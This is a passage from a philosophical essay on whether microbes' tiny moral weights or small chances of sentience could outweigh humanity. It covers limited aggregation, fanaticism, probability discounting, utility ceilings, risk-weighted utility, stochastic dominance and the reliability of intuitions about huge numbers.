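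Wu replies that permissible choices can add up to an impermissible series, even when no risk is involved. Suppose you can't rank coffee against tea, even when a dollar is added to one of them. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday you may choose coffee over tea plus a dollar. You end up with one of each, but the opposite choices would have given you the same drinks and two dollars. The corridor may therefore show that we can't judge a policy one step at a time, rather than that headaches outweigh lives.

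The small-chance form of the microbe problem raises the separate question of how strong a claim is when its holder probably has nothing to lose. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) discusses a similar case. We can either remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, or save a hundred Texans who will otherwise certainly die. Removing the risk saves 800 people on average.

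Most defenders of limited aggregation would have to save the Texans. The ex ante approach is to discount each person's claim by the probability of harm, so each New Yorker has a ten-thousandth of a claim against death, which is too small to count. Many who take the ex post approach, and so look at how things may turn out, reach the same verdict because there is probably no outcome in which any New Yorker dies. Either approach would also exclude microbes with a 10^-18 chance of having the full moral weight of a human.

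Francis thinks both are wrong. He tests the ex ante approach by imagining a lottery that will select a trillion of the quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy to die. We can save either the trillion or the left hand of a Californian called Ted. Each Andromedan faces only a one-in-a-million risk, so the approach seems to favour saving Ted's hand. He objects that the ex post approach fails to respect the separateness of persons. He concludes that a small risk of a serious harm is relevant to the certainty of the same harm, and that we should protect the New Yorkers.

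If his conclusion extends to doubts about sentience, microbes' claims again outweigh ours in the small-chance form of the argument. As with the New Yorkers, either all of them would be harmed or none would, and each would have a great deal to lose in the unlikely case. But the New Yorkers certainly have lives to lose, whereas microbes may have no well-being and so fail step 1 of Voorhoeve's rule. A defender could say that doubt about whether a being can be harmed differs from doubt about whether it will be, but they would need to explain why, because someone who ignores a being that turns out to feel pain has wronged it whatever the source of the doubt.

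### Where no large claim is at stake

Limited aggregation prevents large sacrifices by individuals, but not small sacrifices by everyone. Suppose a nematode's life has a millionth of the weight of a human life, and a claim counts only if it is at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Nematodes' claims then don't count against a human loss of more than about a month of life. But a policy that took one day of life from every human and saved all 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes would save the equivalent of 4.4 × 10^14 human lives and lose the equivalent of about 280,000. Limited aggregation would favour the policy, and could favour it again the next day. Tomlin suggests that defenders apply the rule to a whole series of decisions at once, which would cap the sacrifice at about a month per person.

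Bacteria with a moral weight of 10^-18 would hardly ever win this way, since almost any human interest excludes their claims. Those claims would determine a choice only when no person or larger animal has a stake in it, such as which of two lifeless planets to seed with microbes, if those microbes have claims before they exist.

Budgets also pose a problem for limited aggregation. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, which could pay for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could also afford one operation and half the pills, so no two individual claims exclude each other and, strictly speaking, step 2 never applies. The same is true of a funder who divides money between people and microbes. The simplest repair is to drop every claim that is irrelevant to the strongest one under consideration, but this can rule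 out cheap help for many people for the sake of a dying patient whom the hospital is going to save anyway.

The view also leaves largely open which outcomes are better. Voorhoeve and Scanlon are concerned with whom we ought to help, so someone can follow them, save the young adult, and still believe that the world would have been better with the bacteria alive. A consequentialist who believes this will save the bacteria, because consequentialists think we should always bring about the best outcome. Larry Temkin avoids this problem by applying limited aggregation to outcomes as well, but he then has to consider giving up the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

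A claim also has to belong to someone. Sebo's choice between creating a small human population and a vast population of ants involves no one who already exists, so it is unclear whose claims to compare. Lohmar notes a related difficulty for small animals, since large-scale changes to their living conditions usually change which animals are born. Bacteria near the ocean surface are replaced so quickly that almost any lasting policy concerns cells that don't exist yet.

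## Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

Limited aggregation works best as a reply when the beings in question can gain only a little. But a microbe that can feel pain might have a great deal to lose, even though the chance that it feels anything is small. Someone who still wants to put humans first can reject premise 4, that we should choose the option with the highest expected total. They then need another rule for choosing when a good is enormous and its probability is tiny.

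### What fanaticism claims

Fanaticism is the view that a large enough good can make up for any low probability of getting it, as long as the probability is above zero. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite amount of value v, there is some larger finite amount V such that getting V with that probability, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

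Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. There is a tiny chance that this research would bring infinitely many blissful lives into existence. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is one in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this seems intuitively wrong to him, but he thinks every way of avoiding the conclusion is worse.

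Pascal's bugging is the same kind of choice. Let v be the value of all living humans, 8 × 10^9, and suppose there is a 10^-18 probability that each microbe has full human weight. Fanaticism implies that we should save the microbes rather than humanity if there are enough of them, but it doesn't specify how many. Under the expected-value rule, the threshold is 8 × 10^27, which the world's 10^30 microbes exceed.

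So a person could accept fanaticism and still put humans first, because they think the probability is closer to 10^-25. Someone who rejects fanaticism by ignoring every probability below 10^-20 would still have to put microbes first if they thought the probability was 10^-18.

A good reply to Pascal's mugger is that the more he promises, the less likely he is to deliver, so paying him may never become worthwhile. This reply fails against the bugging, because Sebo's microbes certainly exist and only their moral status is in doubt. Finding more of them doesn't make it less likely that a microbe feels something. The microbes are easier to deal with in another respect, because a mugger can always promise more when you refuse, while the number of microbes stays at about 10^30.

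### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then keeps offering tickets, each with ten times as many years as the last and a probability 0.1% lower.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
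|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

Each trade looks like an excellent one. Yet anyone who accepts all 50,000 has given up a certain year of life for almost no chance of anything, and will very probably die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

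- **Recklessness.** A sure thing, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point, a slight fall in the probability of a good outweighs any increase in its size.
- **Non-transitivity.** One prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

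The gamble on real microbes is much less favorable than the devil's. Going from certainty to a probability of 10^-18 takes about 41,400 successive cuts of 0.1%. Over those steps, the payoff grows from 8 × 10^9 to 10^30, or about 0.11% per step. A person can turn down a 0.11% larger payoff at a 0.1% lower probability without being timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. A mild dislike of risk is therefore enough to put humans ahead of the microbes that exist. Timidity is needed only to put humans first no matter how many microbes there might be.

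Timidity is hard to defend in general. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can change the prize to 10,000 lives in 99 out of 100 payouts and 999 lives in the other one. This is clearly an improvement. We can then raise the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lower the rare one to 998, and so on. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, then a large enough prize makes up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory implies that somewhere in a series like this, multiplying the usual prize by ten did not make up for saving one fewer life in the rare payout.

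Kosonen presents another argument in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. Suppose we can create a trillion happy lives with a probability of 1%, or a thousand with a probability of one in a million. The two options would work in different circumstances. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant planet we can't affect will have a thousand happy lives if the circumstances are those where the first option works, and none otherwise. If we choose the second option, the universe has a 1.0001% chance of containing a thousand of these lives. If we choose the first, it has a 1% chance of containing a trillion and a thousand. Anyone who thinks the distant planet is irrelevant must still prefer the first option, and so must accept a slightly lower probability in return for a much larger payoff. The same reasoning works for other numbers, so it rules out timidity altogether.

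Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. You win 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The game has infinite expected value, so it is better than any prize it can give you. Whatever you won, you would swap it for another play, even though the second play is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either implies that some gamble like this is better than any of its prizes, or violates the even more basic principle that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

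A reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. Someone who accepted Pascal's bugging for this kind of reason wouldn't end up putting microbes first, because the 10^30 microbes on Earth are finite in number. Even a far smaller chance of creating infinitely many happy beings of any kind would come before them.

The argument from distant planets doesn't clearly support fanaticism either. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's version of that argument and a related one by Wilkinson. Kosonen explains a difficulty with their general principles by comparing the St Petersburg game with a second version that always pays one unit less. The original game is clearly better. If events elsewhere never affect a ranking, then two original games, one here and one on the distant planet, are better than two of the lower-paying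 ones. But the games can be linked so that both pairs give exactly the same chances of the same totals. The principle therefore has to be limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The limited principle is enough for the argument above, but the limit makes it less clear why we should trust the principle.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that we can stop using when huge values make it fail. That may be reasonable for the devil's offers, which nobody will ever receive. It is less help to someone who has to decide whether microbes should count, because setting decision theory aside doesn't tell them which option to choose.

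### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. If the cutoff is one in a billion, microbes with a 10^-18 chance of mattering drop out of the calculation. This rule applies to outcomes, whereas evidence thresholds exclude beings, so it would also ignore a chance of saving humans if that chance fell below the cutoff.

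Smith argues that people can't work with infinite precision, so any rule they can follow must allow some margin of error. This includes the rule that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, which becomes a rule that we may ignore probabilities up to some small number. Wilkinson replies that this new rule must then have a margin too, which would let us ignore probabilities up to twice that number, then three times, and eventually all of them.

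Monton appeals to the fact that we live only once. Maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who will face the same gamble so often that gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for a one-in-a-trillion chance to average out. Wilkinson thinks this is less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of a vast number of people, and if they all take such gambles, some will succeed.

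This reply doesn't work for microbes. If a million funders each give up something for microbes because of a 10^-18 chance that microbes are sentient, they have all bet on the same fact, and most likely they will all lose. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) illustrates how bad a policy of taking such bets can be. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin that will almost certainly condemn everyone to fifty years of torture but might create an astronomical number of happy planets. Humanity accepts 20 million times because each toss has a high expected value. The chance of winning even once is negligible, so the likely result is a billion years of torture.

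So there is a good case for discounting in the small-chance form, but the rule is hard to state and gives absurd results near the cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance just below the cutoff of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one life, even if the two probabilities differ by less than a trillionth of a percent. And a person who ignores probabilities below 0.00001 must still give up any sure thing for a 0.000011 chance of something good enough.

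The result can also depend on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and we put the chance that microbes are sentient at one in 100,000. We could divide that possibility into a thousand more specific ones, according to how much a microbe would feel. Each would have a probability of about one in 100 million, so we would ignore them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes together before discounting, until each group is likely enough to count, but someone then has to decide which outcomes are neighbours.

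Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting that avoids this. We rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at either end, except to break ties. An outcome is at the good end if the chance of getting something at least that good is below the cutoff. Since this chance includes the chances of all better outcomes, dividing them more finely makes no difference, and microbes with a one-in-100,000 chance of sentience still count. Beckstead and Thomas still reject tail discounting because it makes the same abrupt change at the cutoff.

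*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* starts with gambles in which every outcome is improbable, such as a draw among millions of different prizes. Nobody should ignore all the outcomes, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. The paper argues that any such procedure either still gives fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences.

Even people with a clear procedure for discounting tiny probabilities may pay for a series of trades and end up where they started but with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains how preferences can turn someone into a money pump in this way, and *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that people who discount are vulnerable to it.

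For example, suppose a charity's trustees ignore probabilities below one in a million. They have a 1% chance of winning a grant, which would either save one child or help nematodes. If nematodes are sentient, helping them would do as much good as saving a million children, but the trustees put the chance that they are sentient at one in 100,000. Their application says the money is for nematodes. Nematodes will benefit only if the charity wins the grant and nematodes are sentient, which has a probability of one in ten million. The trustees ignore that possibility and pay a small fee to change the application to the child. If they win, the chance of helping nematodes becomes one in 100,000, which is above their cutoff, and the expected benefit equals saving ten children. So they pay another fee to switch the money back to nematodes. Whether or not they win, they end up with what the first application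 would have given them, minus the fees they paid.

The trustees could avoid this by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. But if they won, they would have to spend the money on the child while believing that nematodes were the better choice. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the problem undermines the case for discounting.

### One lottery ticket or many

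Two people can give each microbe the same tiny chance of moral status and get opposite results from discounting. Suppose the chance is one in ten billion and the cutoff for ignoring a probability is one in a billion.

The first person thinks that either all microbes matter or none do, depending on whether a single cell can have feelings. On this view, there is a 10^-10 chance that all 10^30 microbes matter, so discounting tiny probabilities removes them all from consideration.

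The second person thinks each microbe has its own independent chance of moral status. For example, feeling might require a rare arrangement of molecules found in about one cell in ten billion. About 10^20 microbes would then have moral status, give or take 10^10, and the chance that none do would be negligible. Discounting small probabilities doesn't remove these microbes, because it is practically certain that roughly 10^20 of them matter. If each counts as much as a person, they outweigh humanity by more than ten billion to one. Ignoring them because each has only a 10^-10 chance is like selling every ticket in a lottery and expecting not to pay out the prize because each ticket is unlikely to win.

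The expected number of microbes with moral status is 10^20 in both cases, so someone who follows the expected-value rule treats them alike. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* argues that discounting for each individual can give a different result from discounting for the population. For microbes, the probability to compare with the cutoff is therefore the chance that a large number of them matter. If each microbe has a 10^-10 chance of mattering, the chance that a large number do can be anywhere from 10^-10 to almost 1.

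Cases in between are possible. If microbes belong to a trillion species, and each species has an independent 10^-10 chance of being sentient, then about a hundred species would be sentient. With 10^18 microbes in each, about 10^20 microbes would again have moral status. If there are only a thousand independent groups, the chance that at least one is sentient is one in ten million, or one in ten thousand if there are a million groups.

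The first person's view fits most of our doubts much better, because microbes of one kind are built alike and copies of a program share their code. So discounting tiny probabilities removes microbes from consideration for most people who give them a tiny chance of being sentient. But these people must also be confident that sentience isn't a rare accident among cells. If they think there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is, they must compare that probability with the cutoff, and it may well be too high to ignore.

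### A ceiling on utility

Expected utility theory can avoid fanaticism without ignoring any probability. We convert each outcome's total value into a number called its utility, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. If utility rises with total value but never passes some ceiling, increasing an already large prize eventually adds very little utility. No prize, however large, can then make up for a sufficiently low probability.

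Let T be the total value of everything that exists, and suppose that

utility = 10^11 × T / (T + 10^11)

The eight billion living humans have a utility of 7.4 × 10^9 if nothing else matters. The utility of microbes stays below 10^11 however many there are, so a 10^-18 chance that they matter adds at most 10^-7 to expected utility, and humans come first.

A ceiling on utility can also put humans first for a strange reason. Suppose someone is 99% sure that every microbe has the full weight of a human and already has a good life. They can make either all humans or all microbes 1% better off. If microbes matter, total welfare is about 10^30, and utility is so close to the ceiling that improving microbes' lives adds only 10^-10. If microbes don't matter, improving human lives adds about 7 × 10^7. Even after multiplying by the 1% chance that microbes don't matter, helping humans has far higher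 expected utility. This person acts on a possibility they think very unlikely because only then is there much left to gain.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example with the same structure. The people of Utopia are nearly sure that their history has been as good as it appears, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If they put a ceiling on utility to avoid long shots, they may have to take a different long shot, and benefit a few people if the conspiracy is real rather than everyone in the far more likely event that it isn't.

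Kosonen objects that combining a ceiling with the total view can lead us to choose prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose there are ten billion people and we use the formula above. We can toss a fair coin that gives everyone a welfare of 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, or we can give everyone 4.9 for certain. The coin toss gives each person an expected welfare of 5. But its expected utility is 2.5 × 10^10, compared with 3.3 × 10^10 for the certain option, so we would have to choose the option that gives everyone less expected welfare.

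Defenders of a limit on how good things can get also need a limit on how bad they can get. Otherwise, a tiny chance of enormous suffering could still decide everything. Beckstead and Thomas find the second limit less plausible, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad when there have already been many.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory allows people to dislike risk without changing how good they think outcomes are. Beckstead and Thomas describe how it values a prospect that gives a good y with probability p and nothing otherwise. Expected utility theory values this prospect at p times the utility of y. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where the function r rises from 0 to 1 and represents the person's attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes risk might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%.

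With this function, a 10^-18 chance that microbes each have full human weight gets a weight of 10^-36. Saving all 10^30 of them is then worth a millionth of one human life. Much milder discounting would also put humanity as a whole first, since any power of p above about 1.12 is enough.

But the theory doesn't rule out fanaticism. For any given probability, multiplying by r(p) shrinks the payoff by a fixed factor, so a large enough payoff can always make up for it. At a probability of 10^-18 with the squared function, 8 × 10^45 microbes would match humanity's total. With a higher probability, the microbes that already exist would be enough. If the chance is 10^-8, the figure Tomasik once used for bacterial sentience, their total after squaring the probability is still 10^14, over 10,000 times humanity's.

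Risk aversion can also push in the opposite direction, towards helping microbes, when the risk is that they are suffering without our knowing it. Suppose we can either give every human a benefit worth 1 or prevent microbe suffering that would amount to −10^30 if microbes were sentient, which has a probability of 10^-18. On Buchak's theory, we value an option by starting with its worse outcome and adding the improvement that the better outcome would bring, multiplied by r of the better outcome's probability. If we help the humans, the better outcome has a probability of 1 − 10^-18, which r squares to give about 1 − 2 × 10^-18. Helping the humans is then worth 8 × 10^9 − 2 × 10^12, whereas helping the microbes is worth 0 for certain. The ordinary expected value calculation already favours the microbes by subtracting 10^12, and risk aversion doubles the amount subtracted.

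### Wanting to make a difference

Many people would be unwilling to spend their lives helping microbes because they would very probably achieve nothing. We can make this a rule by judging actions by the difference they make, rather than by the whole state of the world, and giving less weight to actions that probably make no difference. Helping microbes with a 10^-18 chance of sentience then ranks low, while saving a child ranks high. What happens on distant planets doesn't affect the ranking, because our actions don't change it.

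Beckstead and Thomas mention this idea briefly and cite objections that Hilary Greaves and colleagues raised in 2022. The following example, adapted with small numbers from a table that Kosonen uses for another purpose, shows one thing that can go wrong. A safe action creates one happy life for certain, and a risky one creates four if a particular event occurs and none otherwise. We can't affect the number of happy lives elsewhere, but it depends on the same event.

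| | 40% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky action | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both actions lead to a total of 1, 2, 3 or 4. The safe action gives a 40% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 4, while the risky action gives a 20% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 4. The chances of 2 and 3 are the same for both. The risky action is clearly better for the world, although it makes no difference 60% of the time. With a hundred possible totals instead of four, the risky action could make no difference 98.9% of the time and still be better in the same way. Anyone who chose the safe action would be choosing a worse prospect for everyone else to be sure of having helped.

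### Dominance and an uncertain universe

The risky action in the table stochastically dominates the safe one. For every total, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that total or better, and for some totals it gives a higher chance. Nearly everyone agrees that we should choose a dominant option. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes that rationality requires only this, so if neither option dominates the other, we may choose either.

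Tarsney argues that this is less permissive than it may look. A 99% chance of saving a thousand people doesn't dominate saving one person for certain, since the safe option has a better chance of saving at least one. But in his view, anyone who cares about the total value of the world is deeply uncertain about how good or bad the rest of it is. As the table shows, such uncertainty can make a gamble dominant when it wouldn't be on its own. He finds that many ordinary gambles with a high expected value become required as a result, while gambles that depend on a small enough probability of an extreme payoff generally do not.

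The table also shows why the probability matters. At a probability of 10^-18, the trick works only if there are more than 10^18 other possible totals, each less likely than the payoff. If the safe option saved all eight billion humans, our uncertainty about the rest of the universe would have to span about 8 × 10^27 human lives.

Somebody might be that uncertain, especially if they think the universe is full of microbes, but their uncertainty would be of the wrong kind. In the table, the risky action succeeds when there is least value elsewhere. But if microbes on Earth matter, microbes elsewhere presumably do too, so helping ours does good only when the total is already extreme. Helping microbes therefore gives a better chance than helping humans of reaching the very highest totals, and a worse chance of reaching more ordinary ones. Unless independent uncertainty is wide enough to span both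 ranges, neither option dominates, and Tarsney's rule permits both.

This permits people to put humans first but gives them no reason to do so. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to leave the ranking undefined whenever neither option dominates, and favors using dominance as a backup when expected values fail. Tarsney has also defended a middle position. According to a forum summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he argues that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that neither the gamble nor the sure thing is required, rather than insist on the sure thing. On this view, reasonable people may choose either way in Pascal's bugging.

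### When the small weight is certain

All these rules concern probability, and the small-weight form has no small probability to ignore or adjust. At a weight of 10^-18 each, saving the microbes is worth 10^12 for certain. Buchak's function doesn't change the value of a certain outcome, because r(1) is 1. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference can do so by helping the microbes. Even Tarsney's permissive rule requires us to save the microbes, because a certain 10^12 dominates a certain 8 × 10^9.

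A ceiling on utility doesn't help if it applies to the total value of everything. On the formula above, the microbes' total value of 10^12 has a utility of 9.1 × 10^10, and humanity's 8 × 10^9 has a utility of 7.4 × 10^9. The gap is smaller, but microbes still rank higher, as they must under any formula in which more total value always means more utility. To change this ranking, the ceiling has to limit what microbes can contribute even when their weight is certain. A separate ceiling for each kind of being does this, but it is a claim about value rather than risk, and it has the problems of dividing beings into kinds.

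Many people will have doubts that fall between the two forms. Someone might be 1% confident that pursuing a goal is enough for moral status, and think that a microbe would then have 10^-18 of a human's weight. In human units, the microbes' expected total is 10^10, slightly more than humanity's. No reasonable cutoff would exclude a 1% chance. Squaring the probability reduces the microbes' total to 10^8 and puts humans first, but microbes would come first again if this person's confidence rose above about 9%.

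## Whether intuitions about huge numbers are evidence

Most people who look for a cutoff, a ceiling or a threshold do so because they are already sure that microbes can't matter more than humanity. There are independent arguments for some of these limits, but most of their appeal comes from that conviction. Several philosophers think the conviction is very weak evidence, because nobody can trust their intuitions about a number like 10^30.

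### How the reaction could mislead us

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that Parfit's repugnant conclusion is true and tries to explain why it seems false. One of his explanations is self-interest. When we compare a small, very happy world with a huge, mediocre one, we tend to imagine living in each and prefer the happy one. That preference depends only on how well off we would be, so it ignores the extra lives whether or not they matter. Jeff Sebo also distrusts our intuitions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote his remark that "our moral faculties are outdated", and they wonder whether moral intuitions might fail here as badly as our sense of how rocks fly would fail if we applied it to light near a black hole.

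Huemer also draws on the philosopher John Broome's warning that beyond a certain size, all large numbers seem much the same to us. Most of us would be hardly more excited by the promise of a billion years of pleasure than by the promise of a million. We are also bad at compounding small quantities. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Similarly, 10^30 weights of 10^-18 add up to 10^12, even though each weight may feel too small to add up to anything.

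Finally, Huemer thinks we underrate lives that are only slightly good. We imagine being bored by a lifetime of mild pleasure, so we picture a life that is slightly bad instead. The difficulty is worse with a bacterium, because we have no idea what to picture.

Huemer suggests correcting for unimaginably large numbers by shrinking the other side of the comparison. Some philosophers hold that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. If we shorten the ecstasy to one second, a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better. We can try this with microbes by comparing a benefit to all 10^30 of them with sparing one person a second of itching. Most people would probably still spare the person. If so, the reason is that they don't believe a bacterium has any welfare, and the size of the numbers has little to do with it. That is a reason to doubt premise 1, but not to doubt that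 welfare adds up.

### Working up from numbers we can imagine

The main reply to this scepticism is that we can work up from smaller numbers. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, considers whether two years of excruciating torture for one person could be less bad than a huge number of hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and each felt by a different person. He grants that we can't imagine enough hangnails, and asks what we would think if we could. We can compare the torture with four years' worth of hangnail pains, then keep doubling the amount until we reach 128 years' worth. Many of us are as sure at the end as at the start that the torture is worse. Pummer argues that if some larger number would change our minds, our confidence should fall as we approach it. Since it doesn't fall, we have reason to think that no number would be enough.

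But 128 years may be far too short to change our minds. Suppose 10,000 hangnail pains are as bad as one second of torture. Two years of torture are then as bad as about 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years' worth. Since 128 years is only about a ten-thousandth of that, we shouldn't be surprised if our confidence hasn't changed. Pummer considers a similar exchange rate and replies that many of us stop accepting it once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, when the numbers are still small enough to imagine. That is a better argument because it relies on a change we can notice in ourselves.

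Neither version helps much with bacteria. If a bacterium has 10^-18 of a person's moral weight, it takes 10^18 bacteria to match one person. Pummer thinks some football fans can grasp the size of a stadium crowd, which might be 100,000. Even on the total view, one person outweighs 100,000 bacteria by ten trillion to one. We would therefore expect people to be sure that the person matters more, and to stay sure as the number of bacteria rises from ten to 100,000, whether or not the bacteria's moral weights add up.

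Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the sceptics' case unconvincing. The evidence he examines includes scope insensitivity, people's tendency to respond only weakly as the number of lives at stake grows. This insensitivity is extreme with microbes. If each microbe has 10^-18 of a human's moral weight, microbes outweigh humanity 125 to one, and if each has 10^-25, humanity outweighs them 80,000 to one. Hardly anyone would react differently to the two cases. Someone who thinks the sum is irrelevant will see nothing wrong with that, but a reaction that would be the same whether or not the sum mattered can't help us decide whether it does.

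Scepticism about large numbers also weakens the case for premise 3. Pummer points out that nobody needs to imagine seven billion hangnail pains to know they are worse than 100,000, because more pain is worse than less. This principle implies that the total keeps growing as pains are added, but not that it grows without limit. The claim that the 10^30th bacterium adds as much as the first is also a claim about numbers that nobody can grasp.

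### How far the repugnant conclusion takes us

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues issued a joint statement on how much weight the intuition against that conclusion deserves. The 29 co-authors include Sebo and Broome, as well as Asheim and Zuber, who had designed their rank-discounted formula to escape the conclusion. They agree on three claims:

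- A theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense.
- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may decide whether we should accept it.

They agree for different reasons, and they don't say that the repugnant conclusion is true. Some distrust the intuition for reasons like Huemer's. Others think the proofs that no theory can satisfy all our intuitions are arguments for the repugnant conclusion. Still others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context.

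One of their arguments doesn't carry over to microbes. They note that a theory that implies the repugnant conclusion may never have repugnant implications in practice, because the enormous population it requires may never be possible. But 10^30 microbes already exist. They add that a theory's implications for practical cases may matter more than those for impossible ones. If so, an implication that microbes come first should worry a defender of the total view more than Parfit's imaginary population Z does.

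Spears (2021), a co-author, announced the statement on an online forum, where some readers complained that it contained little argument and looked like an appeal to authority. Spears replied that it takes a substantive position in population ethics. The position is substantive but modest, because it removes an objection to the total view without giving a reason to accept that view.

Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion for people and still reject swamping by microbes. Huemer's proof, like Parfit's route from A to B, ends by equalising everyone's welfare, and that step doesn't work for bacteria because they can have almost no welfare. Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* describes a case much closer to swamping, in which the total view seems to imply that a vast number of oysters or newborn infants, with short lives of mild pleasure, would be better than ten billion flourishing humans.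 We would need a further argument to reach that conclusion from Huemer's premises.

### Treating the absurdity as a fixed point

We can also run the swamping argument backwards. If the four premises imply that microbes come first, and microbes obviously don't come first, then at least one premise is false. Huemer agrees that this kind of reasoning is sometimes right. Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and people knew he was wrong long before anyone could say where the mistake was.

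Someone who is 90% confident in each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be at least 66% confident in the conclusion. If they are also 99% sure that the conclusion is false, they have to revise something, but consistency alone doesn't determine what. Huemer thinks an intuition is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, if several independent arguments oppose it, or if we can explain how a bias would produce it. He would also look more critically at an intuition that no theory supports, especially if a simple theory supports the opposite view.

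By these standards, the sense that microbes can't outweigh us is much weaker than our knowledge that things move, because we constantly see things move but nobody has observed how much a bacterium matters. Zuber and colleagues report that Parfit came to think part of his earlier reasoning was mistaken, because we can't reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. But not all the premises of the swamping argument are strong, and someone who thinks premise 1 is no better than a guess loses little by giving it up.

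Treating the absurdity as fixed also leaves open which premise to reject. A person can be certain that humans come first and still not know whether bacteria have no weight, too little weight, or weights that don't add up. These answers have very different implications for nematodes and ants. *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant* shows how easily we can misread what we find absurd. It describes a variant of the repugnant conclusion that draws the opposite reaction, and suggests that the original may repel us because life's best moments are lost. If a world of microbes repels us for the same reason, our reaction supports ranking some human goods above any amount of lesser ones, but is little evidence about whether small values can add up.

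### A hundred insects for every human

Insects are a harder case for anyone who treats a conclusion's absurdity as evidence against it, because the claim that insects feel something is no longer absurd. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong combine two claims that many people would accept separately. The first is that we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, and the second is that many insects have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. They estimate that there are about 10^19 insects, which together would be owed as much concern as 10^13 humans, over a thousand times the number alive.

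They then apply the same kind of sum to Birch, who wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. They ask who should sit on such a panel, and suggest that a species' share of the seats might depend on its population, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. If insects have a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, the sum is

0.1 × 10^-6 × 10^19 = 10^12

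Insects would have about a hundred representatives for each representative of humans. Birch proposes panels of 150 to 450 people, so the smallest would have only one or two members representing humans. Every city kills huge numbers of insects and other animals each year. A panel with this makeup might think it proportionate to raze London for their sake, though an ordinary panel would never think so.

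The insect figure is probably too high, since Rosenberg and colleagues' estimate for soil arthropods is below 5 × 10^17 when mites and springtails are excluded. On that figure, insects would have at most six representatives for each human one, but humans would still lose every vote.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a philosopher called Birch1, who keeps Birch's principles, sees that human panels would favour humans, and recommends something much more radical. They suspect that Birch1 might have the stronger argument. This isn't quite fair to Birch, who never says that concern should be proportional to a summed total. A critic has to add most of the swamping argument's premises to get from his principles to the hundred-to-one panel. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are right that Birch gives no reason why human interests should dominate, except that the panel members are human.

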